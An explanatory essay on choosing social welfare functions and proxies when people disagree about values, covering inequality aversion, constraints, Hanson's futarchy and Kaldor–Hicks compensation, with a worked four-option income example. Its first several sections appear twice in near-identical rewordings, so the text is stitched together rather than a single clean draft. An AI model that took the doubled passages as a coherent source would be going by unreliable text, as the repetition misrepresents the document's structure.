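# Choosing what to optimise when people disagree about values

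## Objectives, proxies and the ways people disagree about them

Governments, firms and computer programs often use an optimising decision procedure, which is any method that picks the option with the highest expected score. Officials, a market or a computer can run the procedure. The objective function is the rule that assigns a score to every possible outcome. In a public decision, the score is supposed to reflect how well people fare, but people disagree about how to assess that. One response is to agree on a proxy for social welfare, such as national income or average life satisfaction, and use the procedure to maximise it. Critics reply that choosing the proxy involves the same political dispute. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since at least the 1930s, and researchers now face the same problem with AI systems, because someone has to set the systems' objectives.

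### What the procedure needs

An optimising procedure needs a set of options, predictions of what each would lead to, and an objective. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, write the general problem roughly like this:

choose the option d that maximises W(U₁(d), …, Uₙ(d))

Here U₁(d) is how well the first person fares if the planner chooses d, and so on up to Uₙ(d) for the nth person. W is a social welfare function, an objective function that combines these values into one score for the whole society. People who disagree about values hold different welfare functions, even if they agree on every U. Nobody can observe welfare directly, so the procedure usually optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for welfare.

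The simplest social welfare function, W, is the sum of everyone's welfare, an idea that goes back to Jeremy Bentham. To favour a person or group, a planner can raise their welfare weight, which is how much a gain to them counts in the total compared with the same gain to others. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes the textbook picture, in which a real or fictitious "social planner" sets these weights on society's behalf.

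Economists mostly let the weight depend on how well off a person already is. Write u for a person's level of welfare and α for inequality aversion, a number saying how much more a gain to the worse off counts. The standard family is then

W = (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / (1−α)

with the sum of logarithms, log u₁ + … + log uₙ, in its place when α is exactly 1. Under this formula a small gain to a person at level u has the weight 1/u^α. At α = 0 every weight is 1 and W is the plain sum. At α = 1 the weight is 1/u, so a gain counts double for somebody half as well off. The sum of logarithms is also the logarithm of the product, which means that maximising one maximises the other. As α grows without limit, the weight on the worst-off person swamps all the rest and only the minimum matters, a position that economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls.

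The family is popular because, limiting cases aside, it is the only one that meets six conditions for ranking outcomes. The ranking must put an outcome higher when anyone gains, treat people interchangeably, avoid sudden jumps and ignore anyone the choice doesn't affect. It must also be the same in cents as in dollars, and never count inequality as good in itself. Someone who rejects one of these conditions can use other functions. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025), for instance, considers a planner who scores society by a quantile of personal welfare, such as the median.

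### Four options and three winners

Take three groups of equal size, with these incomes in thousands:

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 30 | 90 | **132** | 32,400 | 12 |
| B | 20 | 34 | 60 | 114 | **40,800** | 20 |
| C | 25 | 30 | 45 | 100 | 33,750 | **25** |
| D (status quo) | 11 | 28 | 70 | 109 | 21,560 | 11 |

A has the highest sum, B the highest product and C the highest minimum. D can't come first under any objective in the family, because every group earns more under A. The Pareto principle (if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should choose it) ranks A above D if people care about their own incomes. Someone who accepts that ranking but declines to rank A, B and C against each other has a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked.

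The choice changes where the two leading options have equal scores. As inequality aversion α rises, it moves from A to B at about 0.68 and from B to C at about 1.92. At α = 0.5, options are ranked by the sum of square roots, and A scores 18.43 to B's 18.05. At α = 2, they are ranked by the sum of 1/u, where smaller is better, and C scores 0.0956 to B's 0.0961. A planner who kept the sum but put a fixed welfare weight on Group 1 would switch from A to B at a weight of 3.25 and from B to C at 3.8.

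Whether those numbers are large or small depends a good deal on how one puts the question. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, start from the usual interpretation, in which an inequality aversion of 3 means it is worth taking 8 dollars from one person to give 1 dollar to somebody half as rich, even if the other 7 are lost. That sounds extreme. They then imagine two people with equal incomes and ask how much of one person's income a planner may sacrifice so that the other can grow rich without limit. The answer is all of it at an aversion of 1 or less, half at 2, and about 30 per cent at 3, which makes 3 look rather moderate.

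Surveys have the same problem. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) report that when researchers ask about taking money from richer people and passing part of it to poorer ones, the answers usually imply an aversion to income inequality between 0.1 and 0.5. When researchers ask people to choose between whole societies, one richer on average and the other more equal, the estimates range from 1 to over 3. A planner would choose A based on the first kind of question, but B or C based on the second. Differences between the populations surveyed don't easily explain the gap, because a 2010 study by Pirttilä and Uusitalo is among the sources for both ranges.

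The choice of W also matters outside toy examples. Chen and Hooker trained a program on German credit records for 1,000 people to predict who would repay a loan. Using the same predictions each time, they then divided a fixed fund among 200 test applicants under several welfare functions. Under the plain sum, applicants under 35 received a smaller share of what they had asked for than older applicants did. Under the sum of logarithms, the two groups' shares were closer together, and the bank lent less in total.

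### What people can disagree about

In the four-option example, people agree on the facts, which are the twelve incomes, but disagree about how to weigh one group's gain against another's. Real disputes about values can arise in other ways too.

Adding up welfare requires deciding whose welfare to include. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that each individual may have a different view on whose interests count, among past, present and future generations and other forms of life. Adding a fourth group to the table, made up of people living abroad or not yet born, could reverse any of the rankings. *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training language-model assistants, makes a stranger choice by including the assistant itself. It maximises the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the assistant's "LLM welfare".

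People also disagree about what welfare is. It might be income, satisfied preferences, healthy years of life or how people rate their own lives. Layard and Oparina object to income because it can't capture what it is like to be sick or to lose a job. Their alternative, a 0-to-10 rating of one's own life, also has critics. The example treats income as welfare, which hides another possible reason for choosing B. A person who thinks an extra thousand does little for somebody already on 90 could choose B just by maximising the plain sum of welfare, with no aversion to inequality in welfare.

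The choice of measure can implicitly set welfare weights. Cost-benefit analysis often adds up what each person would pay for a policy, which gives more weight to rich people's preferences because they can pay more. The June 2025 version of Manski's paper discusses a criminal justice case in which this kind of analysis would move police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one.

People can use the same word for quite different distributional aims. In the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *What Does America Owe Its Citizens?* (2026), Manski remarks that "five different people mean five different things" by equity. A country could close every gap between racial groups and still have enormous inequality within each group. If a treatment works better for some groups of patients than for others, a policy cannot both treat all the groups at equal rates and produce equal health.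 No formula removes that conflict, but writing one down shows which aim a policy puts first.

People also disagree about how much the future should count. A discount rate shrinks future gains and losses before they enter the total. At 1 per cent a year, a loss of 1,000 that occurs a century from now counts as 370 today, and at 4 per cent it counts as 20. In 2007 the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus published studies of climate policy that used different rates. Stern used a low rate and concluded that governments should cut emissions quickly and sharply, while Nordhaus used a higher one and recommended slower, more moderate cuts. The rate depends partly on forecasts of economic growth, but as Manski stresses, it is also a judgement about what one generation owes the next, and researchers make it without asking even the people alive today.

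Finally, some people hold that certain acts are wrong whatever they score. For example, they would forbid punishing an innocent person even if doing so raised W. No value of α expresses that view. It limits which options are allowed, which raises the question of how much of people's values the objective contains.

### Values in the options and the constraints

One tidy answer would be to put all the values into W, and Manski (2026) comes close to this in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. He writes that comparing policies requires knowing what constitutes social welfare, which actions are feasible and what the consequences would be. Values determine the first, the political, economic and physical environment determines the second, and science determines the third.

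Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that value judgements also enter through the options and constraints. Listing the options presumes who is deciding and what that party controls. Constraints often carry an ethical demand, but they only rule out options that fail to meet it, so the best remaining option tends to meet it by the smallest possible margin. Their example is a city's transport. A private operator might maximise profit subject to a contract that guarantees some service to poor neighbourhoods, while a public agency might maximise access subject to a budget. Both arrangements account for access and cost, but they can produce very different bus routes. It can also be a mistake to make an ethical demand the sole objective, since a car company that optimised only for safety would build cars that don't move.

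Suppose someone ranks the four options by the plain sum, with no inequality aversion, but adds a rule that no group may fall below 15. That rules out A and D, and B wins. If the floor rises to 22, only C is left. Two people could therefore agree completely on the objective and disagree only about the floor. I think this is a serious correction to the tidy answer, because an agreement that covers W but leaves the constraints to technical staff may have settled very little.

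## Objectives, proxies and the ways people disagree about them

An optimising decision procedure is any method that picks the option with the highest expected score, whether officials, a market or a computer runs it. Governments, firms and computer programs often choose this way. The objective function gives every possible outcome its score. In a public decision, the score should reflect how well people fare, but people disagree about how to assess that. One response is to agree on a proxy for social welfare, such as national income or average life satisfaction, and have the procedure maximise it. Critics answer that choosing the proxy is the same political dispute. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since at least the 1930s, and researchers now face the same problem with AI systems, because somebody has to set their objectives.

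### What the procedure needs

An optimising procedure needs a set of options, predictions of what each would lead to, and an objective. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, write the general problem roughly like this:

choose the option d that maximises W(U₁(d), …, Uₙ(d))

Here U₁(d) is how well the first person fares if the planner chooses d, and so on up to the nth person. W is a social welfare function, an objective function that combines these values into one score for the whole society. People who disagree about values hold different welfare functions, though they may agree on every U. Since nobody can observe welfare directly, the procedure usually optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of welfare.

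The simplest W is the sum, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham. A planner who wants to favour a person or group can give them a larger welfare weight, which sets how much their gains count in the total compared with the same gains to others. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes the textbook picture, in which a "social planner", real or fictitious, sets these weights on society's behalf.

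Economists mostly let the weight depend on how well off a person already is. Write u for a person's level of welfare and α for inequality aversion, a number saying how much more a gain to the worse off counts. The standard family is then

W = (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / (1−α)

with the sum of logarithms, log u₁ + … + log uₙ, in its place when α is exactly 1. Under this formula a small gain to a person at level u has the weight 1/u^α. At α = 0 every weight is 1 and W is the plain sum. At α = 1 the weight is 1/u, so a gain counts double for somebody half as well off. The sum of logarithms is also the logarithm of the product, which means that maximising one maximises the other. As α grows without limit, the weight on the worst-off person swamps all the rest and only the minimum matters, a position that economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls.

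The family is popular because, limiting cases aside, only its functions meet six conditions. They must rank an outcome higher when anyone gains, treat people interchangeably, avoid sudden jumps, ignore anyone the choice doesn't affect, give the same ranking in cents as in dollars, and never count inequality as a good in itself. Someone who rejects one of these conditions can choose other functions. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025), for instance, considers a planner who scores society by a quantile of personal welfare, such as the median.

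### Four options and three winners

Take three groups of equal size, with these incomes in thousands:

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 30 | 90 | 132 | 32,400 | 12 |
| B | 20 | 34 | 60 | 114 | 40,800 | 20 |
| C | 25 | 30 | 45 | 100 | 33,750 | 25 |
| D (status quo) | 11 | 28 | 70 | 109 | 21,560 | 11 |

A has the highest sum, B the highest product and C the highest minimum. D can't come first under any objective in the family, because every group earns more under A. The Pareto principle (if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should choose the preferred one) implies that A ranks above D, provided people care about their own incomes. Someone might accept that ranking but decline to rank A, B and C against each other. They would then have a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others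 unranked.

Setting two options' scores equal and solving for α, the inequality aversion, shows that the choice moves from A to B at about 0.68 and from B to C at about 1.92. At α = 0.5, options are ranked by the sum of square roots, and A scores 18.43 against B's 18.05. At α = 2, they are ranked by the sum of 1/u, where smaller is better, and C scores 0.0956 against B's 0.0961. A planner who kept the sum but put a fixed welfare weight on Group 1 would switch from A to B at a weight of 3.25 and from B to C at 3.8.

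Whether those numbers seem large or small depends a good deal on how one frames the question. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, start from the usual interpretation that, at an aversion of 3, it is worth taking 8 dollars from one person to give 1 dollar to somebody half as rich, with the other 7 lost. That sounds extreme. They then imagine two people with equal incomes and ask how much of one person's income a planner may sacrifice so that the other's income can grow without limit. The answer is all of it at an aversion of 1 or less, half at 2, and about 30 per cent at 3, which makes 3 look rather moderate.

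Survey estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, report that when researchers ask about taking money from richer people and passing part of it to poorer ones, the answers usually imply an aversion to income inequality between 0.1 and 0.5. When researchers ask people to choose between whole societies, one richer on average and the other more equal, the estimates run from 1 to over 3. A planner who relied on the questions about transfers would choose A, while one who relied on the comparisons of societies would choose B or C. Different populations are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a 2010 study by Pirttilä and Uusitalo is among the sources for both ranges.

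The choice of W also matters outside simplified examples. Chen and Hooker used German credit records on 1,000 people to train a program that predicted who would repay a loan. They then used the same predictions to divide a fixed fund among 200 test applicants under four welfare functions. Under the plain sum, older applicants received a larger share of what they had asked for than those under 35. Under the sum of logarithms, the shares were closer together, and the bank lent less in total.

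### What people can disagree about

In the four-option example, everyone accepts the same twelve incomes but disagrees about how to weigh one group's gain against another's. Real disputes about values have more possible sources.

Someone must decide whose welfare to count. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that each person may have a different view on whose interests count, among past, present and future generations and other forms of life. Adding a fourth group to the table, such as people living abroad or not yet born, could reverse any of the rankings. *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training language-model assistants, makes the more unusual choice of counting the assistant. It maximises the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the assistant's "LLM welfare".

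People also differ on what welfare consists of. It might be income, satisfied preferences, healthy years of life or how people rate their own lives. Layard and Oparina object to income because it can't capture the effect of falling ill or losing a job. The four-option example treats income as welfare, which makes the reason for choosing B ambiguous. Someone who thinks an extra thousand does little for a person already on 90 thousand could choose B to maximise total welfare, without any aversion to inequality in welfare.

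The choice of measure can introduce unstated welfare weights. Cost-benefit analysis often adds up what each person would pay for a policy, which gives rich people more weight because they can pay more. Manski's June 2025 version of the paper discusses a criminal justice case in which this kind of analysis would move police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one.

People can use the same word for quite different distributional aims. In the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *What Does America Owe Its Citizens?* (2026), Manski remarks that "five different people mean five different things" by equity. A country could close every gap between racial groups and leave enormous inequality within each of them. If a treatment works better for some groups of patients than for others, treating all the groups at equal rates will produce unequal health, so equalising health will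 require different rates. No formula removes that conflict, but writing one down shows which kind of equality a policy puts first.

People also disagree about how much the future should count. A discount rate shrinks future gains and losses before they enter the total. At 1 per cent a year, a loss of 1,000 a century from now counts as 370 today, and at 4 per cent it counts as 20. In 2007 studies of climate policy, the economist Nicholas Stern used a low rate and concluded that governments should cut emissions fast and hard, while William Nordhaus used a higher one and recommended moderate, gradual cuts. The right rate depends partly on the future state of the economy, but as Manski stresses, choosing one also requires a judgement about equity between generations, which researchers make without asking even the people now alive.

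Some people also hold that certain acts, such as punishing an innocent person, are wrong even if they raise W. No value of α expresses this view, which limits the options that may be chosen.

### Values in the options and the constraints

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, comes close to treating W as containing all the values. He writes that comparing policies requires knowing what constitutes social welfare, which actions are feasible and what their consequences would be. Values determine what constitutes social welfare, the political, economic and physical environment determines which actions are feasible, and science provides the knowledge of consequences.

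Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that value judgements enter through the options and constraints as well as the objective. Anyone who lists the options already presumes who is deciding and what that party controls. Modellers also write ethical demands as constraints. A constraint rules out some options but doesn't affect the choice among the rest, so the best remaining option tends to meet the demand by the smallest possible margin. In their example of city transport, a private operator might maximise profit subject to a contract that guarantees some service to poor neighbourhoods, while a public agency might maximise access subject to a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and cost, but they can produce very different levels of service. It can also be a mistake to turn an ethical demand into the sole objective,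 since a car company that optimised only for safety would build cars that don't move.

Suppose someone ranks the four options by the plain sum, with no inequality aversion, but adds a rule that no group may fall below 15. That rule excludes A and D, and B wins. If the floor rises to 22, only C is left. Two people could therefore agree completely on the objective and disagree only about the floor. An agreement that covers W but leaves the constraints to technical staff may settle very little.

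### How economists pick a welfare function

Someone still has to specify the welfare function, W. In 1947 the economist Paul Samuelson left that to society and gave economists the task of working out the consequences of various value judgements, "whether or not they are shared by the theorist". Society has mostly not specified one. The United States Constitution twice names "the general Welfare" as a goal without defining it, and Manski finds that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has defined it since. Economists therefore conjecture welfare functions, which Manski calls "pragmatic". These rest on some mixture of guesses about society's values, empirical study of what people want, and mathematical convenience.

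Researchers often seem to choose the welfare function W for convenience. Research on income tax in the tradition of James Mirrlees uses a W whose degree of inequality aversion shapes the recommended tax schedule, and researchers have picked that degree themselves. Macroeconomists commonly maximise discounted national product without considering how it is distributed. Manski worries that such functions are remote from what people actually want. In the June 2025 version, he also charges that economists sometimes "use a veneer of pragmatism to conflate science with advocacy", choosing a W because it yields the policy they already favour. As a better example, he cites Britain's National Health Service, which decides which treatments to fund partly by using survey-based estimates of how people value different states of health.

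Asking the public is an obvious remedy, and in August 2025 Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 British adults how valuable it is to raise somebody's life satisfaction by one point from various starting levels, with the step from 2 to 3 set at 100. The median answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49, and the answers together imply an aversion to inequality in life satisfaction of 0.48. But a fifth of respondents said that the questions made no sense to them at all, and in that group the estimate was slightly below zero. Combining the answers also requires an aggregation rule, a method for turning many people's rankings or scores into one, and the result depends on the rule. The median gives an inequality aversion of 0.48, while the mean gives 0.62. Manski sees a regress here, since whoever adjudicates between people's preferred welfare functions needs a second-order welfare function.

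AI developers are in much the same position as the tax theorists, sometimes without noticing. To train a language model, they commonly have people compare pairs of answers and fit a single score to the choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when those people disagree about what a good answer is, the training collapses their judgements into one collective preference and fixes the trade-offs implicitly. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models of that year share out tasks among 12 smaller models of unequal ability. They conclude that most of the 20 strongly favoured total output over equality. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because although every model spread the tasks less evenly than random assignment did, the best return any of them achieved was 69, against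 122 for a simple rule that favoured the strongest performers.

### Three senses of "agreed"

People who recommend an agreed proxy can mean different things by "agreed". A shared proxy is one that everyone thinks is the right thing to maximise. A tolerated proxy is one that everyone can live with, though many would have chosen something else. An enacted proxy is one that a legislature or some other body adopted by a procedure people accept, so even those who opposed it go along with it.

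Shared proxies are hard to find. John Harsanyi in 1955 and John Rawls in 1971 both argued that rational people who did not know their own place in society would all judge it by the same standard, but they disagreed about what that standard would be. Harsanyi thought it would be the sum of everyone's welfare, and Rawls thought it would be the position of the worst off. Applied to the incomes in the table, which is cruder than either of them intended, Harsanyi's standard selects A and Rawls's selects C. Kenneth Arrow, reviewing Rawls in 1973, doubted that such a consensus could exist: "There cannot be any rule that is completely acceptable to all."

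Toleration is a weaker requirement. People who believe in the sum, the product or the minimum all rank B first or second, so B is a natural settlement among them. But accepting B doesn't commit them to accepting the product as a proxy, because the proxy will also be used to score every later set of options, and they haven't agreed to accept whichever options it ranks highest then.

Enactment depends least on people believing that the objective is right. In futarchy, a form of government proposed by Robin Hanson, elected representatives would define a measure of welfare, and betting markets would pick the policies expected to raise it. Citizens who thought the measure mistaken would have to put up with it, much as they put up with a tax law they voted against. Much then depends on the procedure for choosing the measure, and Arrow's theorem limits what any procedure based only on rankings can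 achieve. A government can also adopt an objective well before people agree that it is the right one. Layard and Oparina describe life satisfaction as the implicit objective of the British Treasury's manual for appraising policy, but grant in a footnote that economists still contest whether it is the right measure of welfare.

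## The case for optimising an agreed proxy

A measure of welfare can be useful even if nobody thinks it is exactly right. People who disagree about how much a poor person's gain should count may still agree that some policies leave almost everyone worse off, and a crude measure might be enough to identify those policies. Robin Hanson based futarchy on this idea. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), he argues that democracies often fail to combine what people know, while speculative markets are very good at it.

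### How futarchy works

*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007), an earlier version of the article, describes the design in detail. The elected representatives define the measure of welfare, and agencies calculate it after the fact. Hanson calls the measure GDP+ because he expects it to be an improved version of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. When somebody proposes a new policy, traders bet on how high GDP+ will be if the government adopts the policy and if it doesn't.

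The aim is to compare E[W|N], the value of GDP+ (W) that traders expect if the government adopts the new policy (N), with E[W|Q], the value they expect if it keeps the status quo (Q). Hanson gets these estimates from called-off bets, which are trades that the exchange cancels if their condition fails.

Suppose the agencies report W on a scale from 0 to 1. A bank sells pairs of tickets for $1, with one ticket paying $W and the other paying $(1 − W). The bank takes no risk, because each pair always pays exactly $1. In one market, people trade the first ticket at 61 cents, on the condition that the government adopts the new policy, N. Ana, a trader, thinks W would be 0.64 under N, so she agrees to buy 1,000 tickets for $610. If the government rejects N, she gets her $610 back. If it adopts N and W is 0.64, the tickets pay $640 and she makes $30. If it adopts N and W is 0.58, they pay $580 and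 she loses $30.

Ana only has to think about futures in which N is law, because she gets her money back in all the others. She has a reason to keep buying while the price is below 64 cents, and traders who expect less have a reason to sell. If the price settles at 64 cents, Hanson treats 0.64 as the traders' combined estimate of E[W|N]. Suppose a second market, which works the same way except that its trades stand only if the government keeps the status quo, settles at 61 cents.

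Under futarchy's basic rule, N becomes law when market prices clearly put E[W|N] above E[W|Q]. Hanson suggests one possible definition of "clearly": the gap should be at least twice the bid-ask spread in both markets, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. (The spread is the difference between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will take.) With spreads of 1 cent, the gap would have to be at least 2 cents, so the 3-cent gap in the example is enough. The government adopts N, the exchange cancels the bets on the status quo, and the other bets pay out once the agencies have measured W. The full design adds a delayed veto in case the legislature is about to change the measure.

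*Decision Selection Bias* explains that these prices can mislead because a decision-maker wants to know what each choice would cause, but the markets estimate what will happen given that somebody makes the choice. The blogger Dynomight illustrated the difference with two coins, an example Hanson discusses in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, but will reveal the truth about B a day before the markets close. Traders realise that the organiser will flip B only if it always lands heads, so a ticket on B is worth nearly $1 to them, even though A is the better bet today. When Bolton Bailey ran the experiment, traders priced B far above A.

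Hanson agrees that basing decisions on such prices would be a mistake. He attributes this to new information arriving after traders set the price but before anyone decides. He proposes deciding as soon as the prices are in and letting people with inside information trade. If nobody knows the best time to decide in advance, the organisers can hold a market before each possible time and include waiting as one of the options. This solves the problem with the coins, but a government would need the discipline to keep to the timetable.

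### Why a rough measure might be enough

Hanson's case starts from how easily people can tell, after the fact, whether a nation has done well, and it doesn't depend on their sharing a welfare function. He grants that outsiders know too little about any one person to run that person's life. But he thinks many of these uncertainties cancel out across millions of people, making it reasonably clear that people in Sweden are on average more satisfied with their lives than people in Ethiopia.

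In *Futarchy*, Hanson also attributes much of the difference in wealth between nations to "policies which hurt most everyone in the nation", and says that some people typically understood beforehand why those policies were bad. In the four-option example, the status quo, D, is such a policy, since every group does better under A. If A is the only proposal, it doesn't matter whether the government uses the sum, the product or the minimum, because all three rank A above D.

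This is a strong argument for replacing D, but a weaker one for using a rough measure to choose the replacement. If A replaces D, the poorest group's income rises from 11 to 12, but someone who cares only about that group would prefer C, which would raise it to 25. A measure that can distinguish Sweden from Ethiopia may be far too crude for choosing between A, B and C, and a government that has already dropped its worst policies will mostly face choices of that sort.

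The third part of the argument is aimed at economists, many of whom will recommend a policy because a statistical study suggests that it raises GDP. Hanson argues that they should be just as willing to recommend it when market prices suggest the same thing. If the study is persuasive, it should persuade the market's speculators too, and if they still disagree, Hanson thinks they probably have good reasons.

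The argument works against an economist who treats a gain in GDP as sufficient reason to adopt a policy, but most economists are probably more cautious. When they recommend a policy because it raises GDP, they have usually also checked its other effects and found nothing terrible. Under futarchy, traders have no reason to check those effects unless the measure includes them or they might lead a court or the veto to block the policy.

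Futarchy also depends on how well the markets predict. Hanson cites studies in which betting markets beat national polls at predicting American presidential elections 451 times out of 596, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales in 6 cases out of 8. He acknowledges that no study had directly compared speculative markets with academic-style institutions. Elections and printer sales also have clear results within months, whereas the effect of a policy on GDP+ could take decades to appear. Hanson doesn't claim to have shown that futarchy would work. He compares himself to an engineer who will pursue an idea with a 5 per cent chance of success if the payoff is thirty times the cost of trying.

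### What GDP+ might contain

The simplest version of GDP+ in the 2007 text is an average, over the indefinite future, of the square root of each period's GDP, with later periods discounted at a few per cent a year. Taking the square root affects choices only when outcomes are uncertain or vary over time, because a higher GDP always has a higher square root. An even chance of a GDP of 81 or 121 averages 101, but its average square root is 10, the same as for a certain GDP of 100, so the measure is slightly risk-averse. It does not depend on who gets the money within any one period.

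A second version sums the square roots of the subgroups' GDPs, so it does take distribution into account. The table applies both versions to the four options, treating each group's income as its GDP, and includes a version with logarithms for comparison.

| Option | Square root of total | Sum of groups' square roots | Sum of groups' logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.49 | 18.43 | 10.39 |
| B | 10.68 | 18.05 | 10.62 |
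| C | 10.00 | 17.19 | 10.43 |
| D (status quo) | 10.44 | 16.97 | 9.98 |

Option A scores higher under both square-root versions, while B scores higher under the logarithm, which is more inequality-averse. Either kind of function would look reasonable in a technical appendix, but Group 1 gets 12 under one and 20 under the other. The argument about Sweden and Ethiopia doesn't help to choose between them.

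The choice also depends on how the subgroups are defined and weighted. Hanson suggests that legislators might define them by place, ethnicity, age or income, and notes that changing their weights could produce affirmative action or discrimination. With square roots, a welfare weight of 1.4 on Group 1 is enough to move the choice from A to B. Moving the boundaries can have the opposite effect. If Groups 1 and 3 live in the same region and the legislature counts them as one subgroup, A wins even with the logarithm, because the richer group's gain offsets the poorer group's loss in the combined figure.

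More elaborate versions could include lifespan, leisure, environmental quality, "cultural prowess" and happiness. Another option is to replace GDP with a different simple measure, such as lifespan. *What a Futarchy should maximize* (2005) discusses this option and expresses doubt that it would increase inequality. Maximising lifespan would create pressure to keep brain-dead patients' hearts beating and to restrict skiing and rock-climbing, but according to the post there is no obvious reason to think these distortions are much different from the biases of existing governments. Comparison with existing governments is a fair standard for any proxy, but people who love climbing would still disagree with people who don't about which biases they would rather live with.

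Monetary policy is a more favourable case, because people already largely agree on which statistics matter. Hanson suggests that a government could score each of the next forty quarters roughly as follows and then take a weighted sum:

score = growth − unemployment − inflation − (the absolute change in each of the three)

Each week there would be three markets in an asset that pays according to the total. Trades in the first would stand only if the central bank raised interest rates that week, trades in the second only if it lowered them, and trades in the third only if it left them alone. If the asset's price in the first or second market stayed above its price in the third, the bank would make the corresponding change.

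Even this formula contains a value judgement, since it treats a point of unemployment as being as bad as a point of inflation. For example, two steady paths might both have growth of 2 per cent. The first has unemployment of 5 and inflation of 3, and scores −6. The second has unemployment of 4 and inflation of 4.5, and scores −6.5, so the first wins. If unemployment counts double, the scores are −11 and −10.5, and the second wins. Hanson accepts that specialists sometimes disagree about these weights, but says they mostly disagree about how to achieve the outcomes. If so, the list of statistics is close to a shared proxy, and a central bank could probably get people to tolerate some set of weights.

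Companies may be an even easier case. Hanson imagines one that fires its chief executive if traders clearly expect the shares to be worth more without that person. Shareholders mostly want the share price to go up, so they already agree on a proxy. Employees, customers and other stakeholders would have less reason to accept the share price as the objective. Gelman (2005), in *Questions about Futarchy*, recalls Hanson asking whether Microsoft, a successful "(de-facto) dictatorship", would do better as a democracy. Gelman thought it might work well to let these stakeholders elect representatives with some say in how the company was run.

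### Five ways to choose the measure

*Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure* lists five ways to choose the measure to optimise. In the first, which Hanson calls the most conservative, an elected legislature votes on changes to an existing formula, much as it now amends laws. In the 2007 text, he imagines the legislature starting with GDP. Supporters of a change would point to real or hypothetical choices that the new formula gets right and the old one gets wrong, and opponents would point to choices where the reverse is true. The representatives would then decide which errors they could best tolerate.

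The second way is to use the nation's market value. The government would make citizenships tradeable and add their total price to the value of the country's real estate and other assets. Hanson says the nation would then act like an apartment complex that maximises its net rents. The third way is to keep asking randomly chosen citizens which of two random packages of statistics they prefer, and fit a function that predicts their answers. This resembles the way developers train language models, and it has the same problem of settling disagreements implicitly.

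In the fourth, each citizen submits a welfare function with scores between 0 and 1, perhaps with help from an organisation they trust, and the government adds the functions together. In the fifth, proposed by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, citizens report each year how well their lives have gone on a scale from 0 to 1, and the measure is the sum of their reports. In polls that Hanson added to the post, the legislature was the most popular choice, followed by market value and the fitted function.

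These methods could easily produce different policies. If citizenships sold in proportion to their holders' incomes, the market value of citizenships would favour A. If people's reports to Merkle's survey rose with the logarithm of their income, his measure would favour B. Hanson also considers only how to trade off quantities that somebody already measures, and leaves aside how to choose them. All five methods can give a government an enacted proxy, but only if people accept the method, and choosing the method is itself a political decision.

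*Response to Suri Re Futarchy* answers a critic, Sunil Suri, who asked whether people could agree on one value to work towards. Hanson replies that, according to standard decision theory, anyone who wants to act consistently must reduce all their values to a single scale, so every consistent alternative to futarchy faces the same difficulty. He adds that a reform needn't improve how people vote on values, as long as it doesn't make that worse.

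The second reply is better. The first shows that a consistent government would act as if it had one objective, but real governments aren't consistent. People who lose a vote on schools can still hope to win one on housing. Hanson wants a single standard measure for almost all big choices. Losing the vote on that measure would be worse for people than losing an ordinary vote is now, so futarchy might make the problem worse.

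### Willingness to pay, with redistribution left to taxes

Economists have an older way to avoid the dispute. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a policy by whether the people who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. In practice, analysts add up what the winners would pay for each policy, subtract what the losers would demand to accept it, and choose the policy with the highest total.

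The four options show why this is attractive. In a move from B to A, Groups 1 and 2 lose a total of 12 and Group 3 gains 30. In a move from C to A, Group 1 loses 13 and Group 3 gains 45. A passes the test both times. Now suppose that Group 3 pays 14 to Group 1 and 4 to Group 2, so that the incomes become 26, 34 and 72. The product and the minimum are then higher than under any of the original options, and the sum is as high as under A, so people who disagree about which of the three measures to use can all support the result. Even if two-fifths of Group 3's payment were lost in the transfer, no group would be worse off than under B or C.

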